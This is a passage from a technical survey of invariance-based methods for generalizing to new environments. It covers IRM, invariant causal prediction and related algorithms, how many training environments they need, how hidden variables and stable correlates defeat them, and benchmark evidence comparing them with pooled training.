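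*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption of a shared variance. The covariance of the spurious features in each environment can be almost anything but must include a random component drawn independently for each environment. The algorithm splits the environments into groups and uses a new group in each round. It looks for the largest set of directions in which the covariances given the label match across the group, and keeps only those directions for the next round.

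A spurious combination that matches in one group is unlikely to match in the next. With high probability, each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions and none of the invariant ones. Thirty-two spurious dimensions take about five rounds and a thousand take about ten, so the number of environments grows with the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions, d_s. The theorem leaves out constants and further logarithmic factors, so it does not give an exact number for a particular task.

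The counts compare as follows:

| Method | Training environments | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| IRM (Arjovsky and colleagues) | more than d − r + d/r are enough | linear mixture, encoder of rank r, linear general position |
| IRM (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | more than d_s are enough, d_s or fewer fail | Gaussian features, one variance for all spurious features |
| ISR-Mean | d_s + 1 | same model, with no condition on the variances |
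| ISR-Cov | 2 | same model, with a spurious variance that differs |
| Iterative feature matching | of the order of log d_s | Gaussian features, randomly perturbed spurious covariances |

Chen and colleagues also show that the older methods still fail in their richer model. With d_s or fewer environments and linearly independent means, some purely spurious feature satisfies IRM's constraint. In some cases, any linear classifier that is accurate enough in every training environment is wrong at least half the time once the spurious means reverse. The required accuracy can be only slightly above chance, so pooled training will often reach it. Chen and colleagues mention a simple algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments in their model, but they describe it as extremely brittle.

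Simulations agree with the theory where its assumptions hold. Wang and colleagues used five invariant and five spurious dimensions and between two and ten environments. ISR-Mean reliably matched the best invariant predictor with six or more environments, and ISR-Cov needed only two when the spurious variances differed. Chen and colleagues used three invariant and 32 spurious dimensions and at most 15 environments, well below IRM's threshold. Their method had the highest test accuracy, and IRM and pooled training needed many more environments.

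Some evidence also comes from real images. Wang and colleagues took networks trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the bird, and replaced only the last layer. Using land and water backgrounds as the two environments, ISR-Mean raised accuracy on the worst group from 62.9% to 76.1%, and ISR-Cov raised it to 82.5%. ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% when only a tenth of the training images had environment labels. The features of a trained network don't follow the Gaussian model, so the theorems don't explain these gains. The gains may have occurred because the networks had already reduced the background to a few directions.

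Both methods need fewer environments, but they require the invariant features to have the same distribution in every environment, given the label. This restriction is serious for reinforcement learning because, like MISA's code matching, both methods have trouble when environments differ in how often each state occurs. If the agent in the gauge example starts further to the right in one environment, its average position for a given reward differs between environments, and ISR-Mean would discard the position as spurious. Theorem 9 allows such differences, which is one reason it requires more environments.

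### Can more data replace more environments?

Zhang and colleagues make a more optimistic claim for block MDPs. They argue that the error bound for a learned state depends on the total number of samples from all the training environments, not on the number of environments.

Theorem 2 bounds the error of a learned transition model in a new environment. Let δ be the model's largest expected error in training, and let L limit how fast the next code can change as the current code changes. Let W₁ be the Wasserstein distance between the codes in training and in the new environment, which is the average distance the codes would have to move for one distribution to become the other. Then

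average error in the new environment ≤ δ + 2L · W₁.

To prove the bound, we pair each new code with a nearby training code. Moving from the new code to the training code changes the model's prediction by at most L times the distance between them. At the training code, the prediction is wrong by at most δ. Moving back changes the true next code by at most L times the same distance. Averaging over the best pairing gives the bound. If δ is 0.01, L is 1 and the new codes are on average 0.5 away from their paired training codes, the bound is 1.01.

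The number of environments doesn't appear in this bound, but the proof assumes that the codes follow the same dynamics in the new environment as in training. The proof also assumes that the limit L applies to the learned model, which the theorem does not state. A code that contains a spurious feature can violate the first assumption. Suppose the feature's current value is z, and its next value is 0.9z plus Gaussian noise in training and −0.9z plus the same noise in the new environment. In the long run, the feature has the same distribution in both environments, so it adds nothing to W₁. But in the new environment the model predicts 0.9z instead of −0.9z, an error of 1.8|z|. Theorem 2 is therefore useful only after the method has found an invariant state.

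Theorem 3 is the bound on a policy's value from the discussion of nonlinear MISA,

(ε_R + γLε_D) / (1 − γ),

where ε_R and ε_D are the largest errors in predicting the reward and the next code. Zhang and colleagues treat keeping these errors small as a regression problem. They cite results for neural networks in which the gap between training and test error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and take n to be the total number of samples.

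Those results concern average errors on new data from the same source as the training data, whereas ε_R and ε_D also cover environments the agent has never seen. No number of samples from the training environments can close this gap. For example, an agent might receive a reward of 1 when the dishes in a kitchen are clean and 0 when they are dirty. In both training kitchens, a light above the sink is on exactly when the dishes are clean. A reward model that reads only the light makes no errors in training, however many samples it is trained on. In a new kitchen with a broken light, it predicts 0 for clean dishes, so ε_R is 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is then at least 100, which is uninformative because returns always lie between 0 and 100. The example satisfies the block assumption, because the dishes are visible in every observation. Adding one training kitchen with a broken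 light would reveal the error within a few samples.

The number of environments matters even when nothing is systematically misleading. Suppose that a policy's average return varies between environments with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that single episodes within an environment vary around its average with a standard deviation of 1. We want to estimate the policy's average return over all environments from E randomly chosen ones, with n episodes in each. The variance of the estimate is

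0.04/E + 1/(En).

Two environments with a million episodes each give a standard error of 0.14. Two hundred environments with 100 episodes each use a hundredth of the data and give a standard error of 0.016, about nine times smaller.

The claim holds for learning the dynamics once an agent has the correct state. A record from one kitchen is then as informative about how dishes get clean as a record from any other, so how well the agent can learn the dynamics depends on the total amount of data. Finding the state, however, still depends on how the environments differ. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere in the paper, saying that their approach replaces the usual demand for many environments with requirements on which kinds of environment the agent sees.

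### Counts from games and control tasks

Agents trained by standard methods have needed far more environments than these theorems suggest. Zhang and colleagues cite two 2018 studies (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues; Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues) as evidence that standard training requires "many thousands of environments" before agents generalize to new ones. Song and colleagues used far fewer, training on 47 levels of Sonic, and found that test reward was far below training reward.

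Zhang and colleagues trained MISA on two or three environments, but this number can't be compared directly with a number of game levels. A new game level usually changes the layout as well as the scenery, so the agent meets unfamiliar latent states and has to learn how to act in them. In the MISA experiments, the researchers kept the latent task the same and changed one known nuisance at a time.

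The rescaled copy in the cart-and-pole experiment has one nuisance dimension, so two environments would meet the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues if their linear model applied. Even a plain background colour can vary in up to three dimensions (red, green and blue), for which the same rule would require four environments. Zhang and colleagues used two, and IRM did poorly in that experiment. The networks were nonlinear and IRM was hard to tune, so the shortage of environments is only one possible explanation.

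## Does invariance separate causes from correlates?

Researchers often describe invariance methods as finding causes. Zhang and colleagues say nonlinear MISA succeeds on new background colours because two environments let it separate what is "invariant, and therefore causal with respect to dynamics" from the rest. Fokoué (2026) makes the same inference in a proof in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, describing a feature whose relation to the target never changes as "invariant and hence causal".

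What Peters and colleagues proved runs the other way. Under their assumptions, the target's parents form an invariant set. They deliberately kept the word "causality" out of their invariance assumption, and they note that several sets can satisfy it at once. To get from "invariant in training" to "causal", we have to assume more:

- The training environments disturb the relation between the reward and every feature that is not a cause.
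- When several sets of features are invariant, the method picks the right one.
- No hidden variable makes a cause look unstable or a correlate look stable.
- The objective that the computer minimizes enforces invariance as defined.
- A learned encoder treats unfamiliar observations as it treated those in training.

Each of these can fail.

### Features that never vary

Zhang and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that with linear rewards and dynamics, sufficiently varied interventions identify the ancestors of the reward. They also state that without such interventions, a state abstraction can be a model-irrelevance abstraction in every training environment and fail in another, as happened with the lamp that was always green in training.

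The same thing happens in prediction. Suppose that the reward is the position x plus noise, and that an indicator L equals 1 throughout training. Consider the predictors

x + w(L − 1).

The predictions on the training data are identical whether w is 0, 5 or 1,000, and so are the training error, the invariance penalty and the result of every statistical test. In a new environment with L = 0, the predictions differ by w.

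A cause that never varies is just as hard to detect. Suppose the reward is x + 3M plus noise, where M is 1 while a motor runs and 0 otherwise, and the motor ran throughout training. Regression puts the 3 into the intercept, so dropping M doesn't increase the training error, but predictions are too high by 3 on average when the motor stops.

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) never returns a constant variable. If a set containing one passes the invariance test, the same set without it makes the same predictions and also passes, so the intersection of the accepted sets excludes the constant. For this reason, ICP correctly leaves out the indicator but also wrongly leaves out the motor. A neural encoder might keep either one, depending on its starting weights and any regularization.

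### Correlations that stay stable

A feature can also vary while its relation to the reward stays fixed. In the earlier case where the gauge's gain is 1 in both training environments and only the variance of the position differs, the sets {position} and {position, gauge} are both invariant, but only the position is a cause of the reward.

ICP accepts both sets and returns their overlap, the position. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for the most accurate predictor that is optimal in every training environment, prefers x + 0.5g because its error is 0.5 rather than 1. If someone then wires the gauge backwards, so that the gain is −1, the expected squared error is

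(1 + 0.5)² + 0.5² = 2.5.

Adding a stable correlate to an accepted set often gives another accepted set with a lower error. IRM then uses the larger set, while ICP's intersection of accepted sets stays the same. If the gain really is 1 everywhere, the larger set is the better choice, and ICP doubles the error without any benefit. Leaving out the gauge also doesn't show that it isn't a cause, because ICP leaves out real causes too when the data are uninformative.

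In real data, many sets of predictors can be invariant. Peters and colleagues looked for what causes American school pupils to go on to earn a bachelor's degree. They split 4,739 pupils into two environments by whether the nearest four-year college was more than 10 miles away. Their test accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets of predictors, though at most one of these is exactly the set of direct causes. When they combined the 90% confidence intervals from all the accepted sets, only two variables had effects whose intervals excluded zero: the pupil's score on an achievement test, and whether the father lacked a college degree. Both are plausible causes, though nobody can check them by experiment.

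*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that choosing among invariant predictors by accuracy can go wrong even when the training environments reveal exactly the right invariances. In its example, the label is +1 or −1, and two inputs, X₁ and X₂, take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the label's average is 0.3X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3X₂ given X₂ alone. The label's relation to the two inputs together changes across environments, so an invariant predictor can use only one of them.

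The environments also differ in a number θ, between −1/6 and 1/3, which controls how often X₂ is zero. Half the expected squared error is

- 0.47 for the predictor 0.3X₁,
- 0.47 + 0.09θ for the predictor 0.3X₂.

If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects X₂. As θ approaches 1/3, X₂ is almost always zero, and the loss rises to 0.5, the same as always predicting 0. The worst loss from X₁ is still 0.47. ICP would avoid selecting X₂, but it would not select X₁ either, because the label has the same distribution in every environment and so the empty set passes the invariance test.

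### When does a pattern extend to new environments?

A relation that holds across many training environments can still fail in others. Kamath and colleagues study families of environments described by one or more parameters, and prove that this can happen even when the data distribution changes continuously with the parameters. Suppose, for instance, that the gauge's gain depends on temperature, and is exactly 1 below 25 degrees but falls steadily above that. A designer could train at infinitely many temperatures below 25 and always find the same gain.

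However, almost any two distinct environments reveal exactly the invariances that hold across the whole family if the method uses IRM's full definition, there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and the distribution is an analytic function of the parameters. A function is analytic if its behaviour in any small region determines its behaviour everywhere.

The theorem holds for "almost" all parameter choices, meaning that the exceptions have probability zero if the parameters are drawn at random. Designers, however, choose them deliberately. Someone who changes the spread of the positions but leaves the gauge alone has picked two environments with exactly the same gain, which is one of the exceptions. The theorem is therefore more reassuring about natural variation, such as differences between factories, than about a simulator in which everything stays fixed until somebody changes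 it.

### Hidden variables

In the original gauge example, the hidden gust did ICP no harm, because it was independent of the position and had the same distribution in both environments. Suppose now that the gust also pushes the agent:

x = A + U, R = x + U.

Here A is where the agent would have been without wind, with variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. The gust U has variance 1, and the gauge has gain 1, in both. The regressions come out as follows:

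| Predictors | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| None | residual variance 5 | residual variance 8 |
| Position | weight 1.5, residual variance 0.5 | weight 1.2, residual variance 0.8 |
| Gauge | weight 1, residual variance 3 | weight 1, residual variance 6 |
| Position and gauge | weights 1.33 and 0.33, residual variance 0.33 | weights 1.11 and 0.44, residual variance 0.44 |

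With enough data, ICP rejects every set of variables and returns nothing, so it misses the position but doesn't identify any false causes. Peters and colleagues argue that hidden variables usually lead ICP to reject all the models, as it does here, rather than select the wrong variables.

IRM does worse. Its constraint rules out using position alone, because the best predictor from position differs between the environments. The single number x + 0.71g satisfies the constraint, because the best weight on it is 1 in both environments. The predictor based on this number has an error of 0.59 in training and 3.41 if someone reverses the gauge.

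Regression also gets the effect of the position wrong. Moving the agent one unit to the right raises its reward by 1, but in the first environment, agents one unit further to the right receive 1.5 more reward on average, because the wind that carried them there also adds to the reward. Fokoué assumes that these two quantities agree whenever the features are causes. A hidden variable that affects both the feature and the reward, as the wind does here, breaks this assumption.

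Peters and colleagues propose a weaker test for such cases. Instead of fitting a regression, it looks for weights that make the distribution of the remainder the same in every environment, and allows the remainder to depend on the features. With weight γ on the position, the remainder is

R − γx = (1 − γ)A + (2 − γ)U.

The variance of the remainder is (1 − γ)² · Var(A) + (2 − γ)². Since Var(A) changes, this stays the same only if γ = 1, the true effect. The empty set and the gauge alone both fail, so the intersection of the accepted sets contains only the position. The usual guarantee against wrong inclusions still holds, provided the environment label is independent of the hidden variables. However, ordinary regression no longer finds the weights, so the method has to search for them separately in every subset, which takes more computation.

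ICP stops being safe when the environments change the hidden variable itself. Take two harbours, one windier than the other, so that the gust has variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. Suppose the gauge is exact (g = U), the position is independent of the gust with variance 1 in both harbours, and the reward is x + U plus noise of variance 1:

| Predictors | Residual variance in the first harbour | Residual variance in the second harbour | Decision |
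|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | reject |
| Position | 2 | 5 | reject |
| Gauge | 2 | 2 | keep |
| Position and gauge | 1 | 1 | keep |

Each included variable has a weight of 1 in both harbours, so ICP returns the gauge and leaves out the position, even though moving the agent would change the reward and breaking the gauge would not. More data would only increase the statistical confidence in this wrong result. The weaker test fails too, because the part of the reward left over after accounting for position contains the gust.

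This doesn't contradict the theorem, since Peters and colleagues rule out interventions on a hidden confounder. But a designer can't easily check that condition, because the variable is hidden. ICP would reject a noisier gauge whose noise had variance 1, because its weight would be 0.5 in the first harbour and 0.8 in the second. With noise of variance 0.01, the weights would be 0.990 and 0.998, and ICP would need a great deal of data to tell them apart.

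ICP has been tested on a real system, where hidden variables are likely. Peters and colleagues used it to predict which yeast genes affect which others, then checked the predictions against experiments that had disabled the supposed cause. Six of the eight predictions strong enough to count were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time, and the top eight predictions of each competing method included only one or two correct ones. When they relaxed a check that rejects poorly fitting models, 9 of 21 predictions were correct. The sample is small, and the data included experiments on many individual genes, which makes them far more varied than two recoloured versions of a task. Still, the result is much better than chance, and it tests causal claims directly.

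### A penalty that differs from the definition

IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, checks only whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the error in some environment. Kamath and colleagues show how much this limitation can matter, using a version of Colored MNIST reduced to two bits. The label Y is +1 or −1. The shape bit matches Y 90% of the time in every environment, and the colour bit differs from Y with probability β, which is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other.

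Under the full definition of IRM, only two predictors are invariant: one that always outputs 0, and one that outputs 0.8 times the shape bit. IRM selects the second. Any two distinct values of β suffice to establish this, so there are enough environments.

To see what the practical version allows, let a be the prediction when shape and colour are both +1, and b the prediction when shape is +1 and colour is −1, with the signs reversed in the mirror cases. Scaling the predictions cannot reduce the squared error if

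(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b.

Both sides are linear in β, so a pair (a, b) that satisfies the equation at two values of β satisfies it at all of them. There are four such pairs. Two are the invariant predictors, (0, 0) and (0.8, 0.8). The others are approximately (0.956, 0.294) and (0.294, 0.956), which both use colour. In the training environments the third pair has the lowest error, so the practical version selects it. Half the expected squared errors are:

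| Predictor | β = 0.2 (training) | β = 0.25 (training) | β = 0.9 (colour reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full definition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, practical version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version does worse than pooled training when colour reverses, even though shape was the better predictor in both training environments. When shape and colour are both +1, the label averages 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other, but the predictor outputs 0.96, which is too high. When shape is +1 and colour is −1, the label averages 0.38 and 0.50, but the predictor outputs 0.29, which is too low. The method misses these errors because it checks only the overall scale of the predictions, where the two errors cancel.

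Adding environments with β below 0.28 would not change the choice, because the practical version picks the shape predictor only if β averages between 0.29 and 0.71 over the training environments. Raising the penalty weight doesn't help either. As the weight increases from zero, the solution moves smoothly from the pooled predictor to the one that relies more on colour.

In this example, all the non-zero predictors in the table output values with the same sign as the shape bit, so each would still classify 90% of cases correctly after the reversal. Their confidence would be wrong, however, which matters more for an agent that compares the sizes of predicted rewards than for a classifier.

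The failure was also milder when Kamath and colleagues trained networks on real digit images. On the original Colored MNIST, where colour is the better predictor in training, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than pooled training. On the new version, the two did about equally badly, and the models with the best training objective scored no better than always answering 0. The calculation predicts that IRMv1 will do worse than pooled training given unlimited data and perfect optimization, but this experiment did not show that. The problem became clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately.

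Finite data cause another problem. With three environments in which shape predicts the wrong label 25% of the time and colour does so 10%, 20% or 30% of the time, the practical version of IRM finds the shape predictor. Kamath and colleagues then changed these percentages by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error. No useful predictor then satisfied the constraint exactly, and the method returned the predictor that always outputs 0. A finite penalty weight tolerates such errors, but nobody has a principled rule for choosing it. IRM has no counterpart to the statistical test ICP uses to decide how much difference between environments chance could explain.

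### Encoders that change their behaviour outside training

For linear encoders, Rosenfeld and colleagues could at least say how many environments IRM needs. Their theorem on nonlinear encoders concerns a different problem, which is that an encoder can behave one way near the training data and another way elsewhere. They use the same model as before, in which the label determines the averages of some invariant and some spurious Gaussian features, and they construct an encoder as follows:

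1. In the space of spurious features, draw a ball around each point where a training environment's data are centred, large enough to contain almost all of that environment's data.
2. For an observation inside any ball, output only the invariant features.
3. For an observation outside all the balls, output the spurious features as well.

The classifier that uses this code has the weights that pooled training would give it. It matches the best invariant predictor inside the balls and the predictor from pooled training outside them.

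In the simplified version of the theorem, each spurious feature has variance 1. The fraction of training data outside the balls is then at most

p = exp(−d_s · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8),

where d_s is the number of spurious dimensions and ε, which is greater than 1, sets the size of the balls. With 100 spurious dimensions and ε = 2, p is about 4 in a million. IRM's penalty on this encoder is proportional to p², apart from factors that grow much more slowly. A training set of a million images would contain about four that could distinguish the encoder from a truly invariant one, and on those four it would probably have the lower error.

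The picture reverses in a new environment whose centre is at least (√ε + δ)√d_s away from all the training centres. With E training environments, the fraction of new observations that fall inside the balls is at most

q = 2E · exp(−δ²) / (√π · δ).

For ten environments and δ = 3, q is about 0.0005. The required distance is then 44, while a data point is typically 10 from its own centre. The encoder lets the spurious features through on at least 99.95% of the new observations. The pooled classifier is wrong more than 97% of the time if it was reasonably good in each training environment and the relation between the spurious features and the label has also reversed strongly enough.

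A robot with such an encoder would ignore wallpaper like the ones it trained with and respond to any other. Nonlinear MISA seems vulnerable to the same problem, because inside the balls the code contains nothing that MISA's classifier could use to guess the environment, and almost no training data come from outside them. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the construction would fail if the training environments covered the whole range of possibilities, but pooled training could then be expected to do just as well.

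One reply is that the theorem shows only that a bad solution exists, not that training finds it. That solution's encoder needs a separate switch around each training environment, and a network may learn something simpler, such as ignoring wallpaper. That may well be true, but then the network's bias toward simple functions protects the agent, rather than the invariance objective.

Kamath and colleagues point out that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, so the encoder can in effect memorize them. They cite Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, who argue that IRM can beat pooled training only when the environments overlap substantially. This limits where the theorem applies, but it also limits where IRM is useful, because IRM's definition compares the average target only for codes that occur in more than one environment. If every training kitchen has its own wallpaper, a code that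 includes the wallpaper never occurs in two kitchens, so it satisfies the definition automatically.

Another reply changes the objective. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues add an information bottleneck to IRM. The bottleneck favours low-entropy codes, which carry little information. They study classification tasks in which the invariant features alone determine the label. Spurious features then add nothing to the prediction, but IRM's constraint doesn't force the encoder to drop them. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the bottleneck does remove them as long as the invariant features in new environments stay within the range seen in training.

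A bottleneck helps with redundant features, but less with the other failures. A lamp that is always green has zero entropy, so a bottleneck does not penalize it. A gauge with a stable gain reduces the error, so a bottleneck drops it only if the designer accepts a less accurate predictor. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction, the spurious features enter the code for only a few training observations in a million, which adds almost nothing to the code's entropy.

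### Must a robust agent know the causes?

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that, under certain conditions, an agent that copes with every change must have found the causes. This is the converse of the earlier question, which was whether an agent that looks invariant in training has found them.

They describe a task by a causal graph that contains the agent's decision, its reward and the other variables. A shift is an intervention on those other variables. The agent may use a different policy for each shift, and its regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best achievable under that shift. They make two main assumptions:

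- The decision does not influence any variable that goes on to affect the reward. It affects the reward only directly.
- The best decision depends on the distribution of the other variables, so no single policy is best under every shift.

If the agent's regret is zero under every shift in a large set, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the reward's ancestors, except in coincidental cases. If its regret is small, they determine an approximate model, and for small enough regret, the model's error grows in proportion to the regret.

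The proof infers probabilities from the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose that staying in harbour gives a reward of 0.3, and that sailing gives 1 if the wind is favourable and 0 otherwise. An observer wants to know the probability p of a favourable wind, but can see only what the agent would do. The observer checks the agent's choice under shifts that leave the wind alone with probability k and otherwise make it unfavourable. Sailing then has an expected reward of kp, so an agent with no regret switches from staying to sailing when kp passes 0.3. If the switch comes at k = 0.5, then p must be 0.6. If the agent's regret can be as large as 0.03, the same switch means only that kp is between 0.27 and 0.33, so p is between 0.54 and 0.66.

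This argument requires a large set of shifts, including every intervention that fixes a variable or remaps its values, and every random mixture of such interventions. There are infinitely many mixtures because k can be any number between 0 and 1, and the argument uses them to locate the switch exactly.

Two or three training environments fall far short of such a set. In the gauge example with reward x + aU, always following the sign of the gauge has zero regret at gains 1 and 2. It also has zero regret at every other positive gain, so nobody could infer from the policy what the gain is or that the gauge does not cause the reward. An agent can therefore be optimal in both training environments without a causal model. The theorem also doesn't show how an agent could achieve low regret under all the other shifts. It establishes only that an agent which does so must have got the causal information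 from its data or from assumptions built into it.

The theorem also does not describe the agents that invariance methods produce, which use one fixed policy and give up reward to be safe. An agent that ignores the gauge earns nothing from the gust, so its regret is 0.56 at gain 1, 0.71 at gain 2 and 0.56 at gain −1. An agent with low regret would have to follow the gauge in the first two cases and do the opposite in the third, which requires knowing how the gauge is wired. The first assumption excludes most reinforcement learning, where actions affect later states and, through them, later rewards.

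Fokoué states a broader necessity theorem, which would cover any algorithm that generalizes to new environments. It includes the claim that a predictor which uses a spurious feature must have a higher worst-case error than the best causal predictor. The gauge example contradicts this claim when the gains are limited. If the gains can only be 1, 2 or 3, the pooled predictor's worst squared error is 0.51, while the error from the position alone is 1. The proof shows that the feature's relation to the target changes between environments, but using the feature can still reduce the worst-case error. How much an agent needs to know about causes therefore depends on which changes it will face.

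## Do invariance methods beat ordinary training on pooled data?

Invariance methods usually don't beat ordinary training on pooled data on standard benchmarks. They do beat it when a shortcut that worked in training reverses in the test, but in most of the experiments that show this, the researchers arranged the reversal. Most of the evidence comes from supervised learning, where a model predicts labels instead of choosing actions.

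### Standard benchmarks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, each with data from several environments. Earlier comparisons had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings, so their results couldn't be compared fairly. On the new testbed, DomainBed, carefully implemented pooled training achieved state-of-the-art performance on every dataset. Both researchers had also co-written *Invariant Risk Minimization*, so they had no obvious reason to favour pooled training.

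They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, such as the weight λ on IRM's penalty. The gauge example shows how hard it is to find such a rule without data from the test environment. If the training gains are 1 and 2 and the designer chooses λ by the error on held-out data from the same two environments, the choice favors pooled training, which has an average squared error of 0.36, compared with 1 for the position alone. Holding out a whole environment also favors keeping the gauge, because a predictor trained at gain 1 has an error of only 0.25 at gain 2, and one trained at gain 2 has an error of 0.52 at gain 1. The designer would need a validation environment in which the gauge fails, and would have to anticipate that failure to create one.

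*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two later results, both from 2021. On WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, IRM had no consistent advantage over pooled training. In natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text. It did better when researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

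Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why pooled training often beats invariance methods on realistic data. The available environments usually aren't enough to identify the invariant features, and even when they are, those features alone may predict poorly in the environment where the model is used.

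*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes another possible cause, which is that adding a penalty raises the training error and so harms predictions in both old and new environments. Its remedy is to minimize the penalty only among models that minimize the training error. This could help with large networks, where many different models fit the training data equally well. It would change nothing in the gauge example, because the training error there has a single minimum, at the pooled weight of 3/7.

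According to *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026), Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that many benchmarks favour pooled training because the shifts leave intact the spurious correlations it relies on. In the gauge example, pooled training does better than using the position alone at gain 3 but worse when the gauge is reversed, so the result depends on which case the benchmark tests. But if naturally collected datasets rarely contain such reversals, reversals may also be rare where people use the models.

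### Tests in which the shortcut reverses

Grunenwald and colleagues ran a well-controlled test of IRM, which they had not invented. Pooled training and IRM used the same frozen language model, DistilBERT, which turns each text into 768 numbers. Each method trained a single linear layer on those numbers, so only the training objective differed. The tasks were to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, the topic of a news article (AG News) and the genre of a film from its plot (IMDB). The researchers created a shortcut in each dataset in three ways:

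- Label: they inserted words that depended on the label. The words matched it 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test.
- Hidden cause: a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted words.
- Selection: they left out some of the examples, so that an existing feature of the text went with the label.

The table gives percent accuracy on data like the training data and on data where the shortcut is reversed. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of reversed cases above which IRM would be more accurate overall.

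| Shortcut and dataset | Pooled, as in training | IRM, as in training | Pooled, reversed | IRM, reversed | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, Amazon | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 | 9% |
| Label, AG News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 | 10% |
| Label, IMDB | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 | 4% |
| Hidden cause, Amazon | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 | 21% |
| Hidden cause, AG News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 | 20% |
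| Hidden cause, IMDB | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 | 24% |
| Selection, Amazon | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 | 24% |
| Selection, AG News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 | 36% |
| Selection, IMDB | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 | 14% |

IRM did better than ordinary training in all nine comparisons on data where the shortcut was reversed, but worse in all nine on data like the training data. The better choice therefore depends on how often the shortcut will reverse. The two methods perform equally well when reversed cases make up 4% to 36% of the data, depending on the comparison.

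These conditions suited IRM because the researchers knew the shortcut and built two environments in which its strength differed. When the shortcut was equally strong in both environments, IRM behaved like pooled training. The researchers caution that results could change if the whole language model is trained, since a larger model has more ways to satisfy the penalty without ignoring the shortcut.

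They then tested a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in 397,000 biographies, but resampled the data to control its strength. For ten pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, gender matched the usual pattern 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never in the test. They also made a quarter of the labels wrong. IRM raised average test accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8% and helped with every pair. The gain was larger for similar professions (44 points) than for dissimilar ones (27 points), probably because similar professions are harder to tell apart using the rest of the text, which makes gender a more useful cue during training.

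In another experiment, they inserted actors' names into film reviews, pairing one name with positive reviews and another with negative ones. A misleading name lowered the accuracy of a model trained on pooled data by 18.6 points. With a penalty weight of 10, IRM reduced this drop to 14.6 points, and overall test accuracy rose slightly, from 73.9% to 74.5%. A weight of 100 reduced the drop to 4.9 points, but overall accuracy fell to 70.4%. The best weight therefore depends on how common misleading names will be.

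Some of the apparent benefit of an invariance method can come from the data that researchers make for it. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) gave the birds in Waterbirds generated backgrounds. They trained a network to produce similar codes for the same bird on different backgrounds, then trained it to classify with GroupDRO, which focuses on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for pooled training. Training on the same images without matching the codes still reached 89.6%, so the invariance step accounts for about 3 of the 22 points. GroupDRO on the original images reached 91.6%, so most of the gain did not require the generated backgrounds either.

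### When to keep a spurious feature

Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the causal approach more directly by comparing predictors that use only causal features with predictors that use all features. Zuo and Wang cite this study as part of the evidence that causal predictors often fail to beat pooled training and can do worse, even when the test environments differ substantially from the training ones. Salaudeen and colleagues' objection applies here too, because a causal predictor can gain little if the non-causal features stay reliable.

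Zuo and Wang offer an explanation that will be familiar from the gauge: a feature that isn't a cause can carry information about a hidden cause. In their example,

Y = C₁ + C₂ + ε_Y and X = C₁ − C₂ + ε_X,

where C₁ is hidden, C₂ and X are observed, and C₁, C₂ and both noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. With no shifts in training, pooled regression predicts Y to be 1.5C₂ + 0.5X. Its error is 0.5C₁ − 0.5ε_X + ε_Y, which has variance 1.5. The causal predictor, C₂ alone, has an error variance of 2. If the noise in X grows to variance q, the pooled predictor's error variance becomes 1.25 + 0.25q, so X is worth keeping until q exceeds 3.

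More generally, let β be the weight that pooled regression gives X, and let m be the difference between the mean of C₁ in the new environment and its mean in training. As long as the variance of C₁ stays at 1, dropping X is better exactly when

Var(X) − Var(C₂) > (2 + (2 − β)m²) / β.

The left side is 1 + q, so with β = 0.5 and m = 0, it equals the threshold of 4 when q = 3. The agent can estimate the left side from observations without seeing Y. A change in the mean of the hidden cause raises the threshold, so it only makes X more useful.

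Their method, environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS), learns a rule of this kind from data:

1. Fit one predictor to the pooled data for each set of features.
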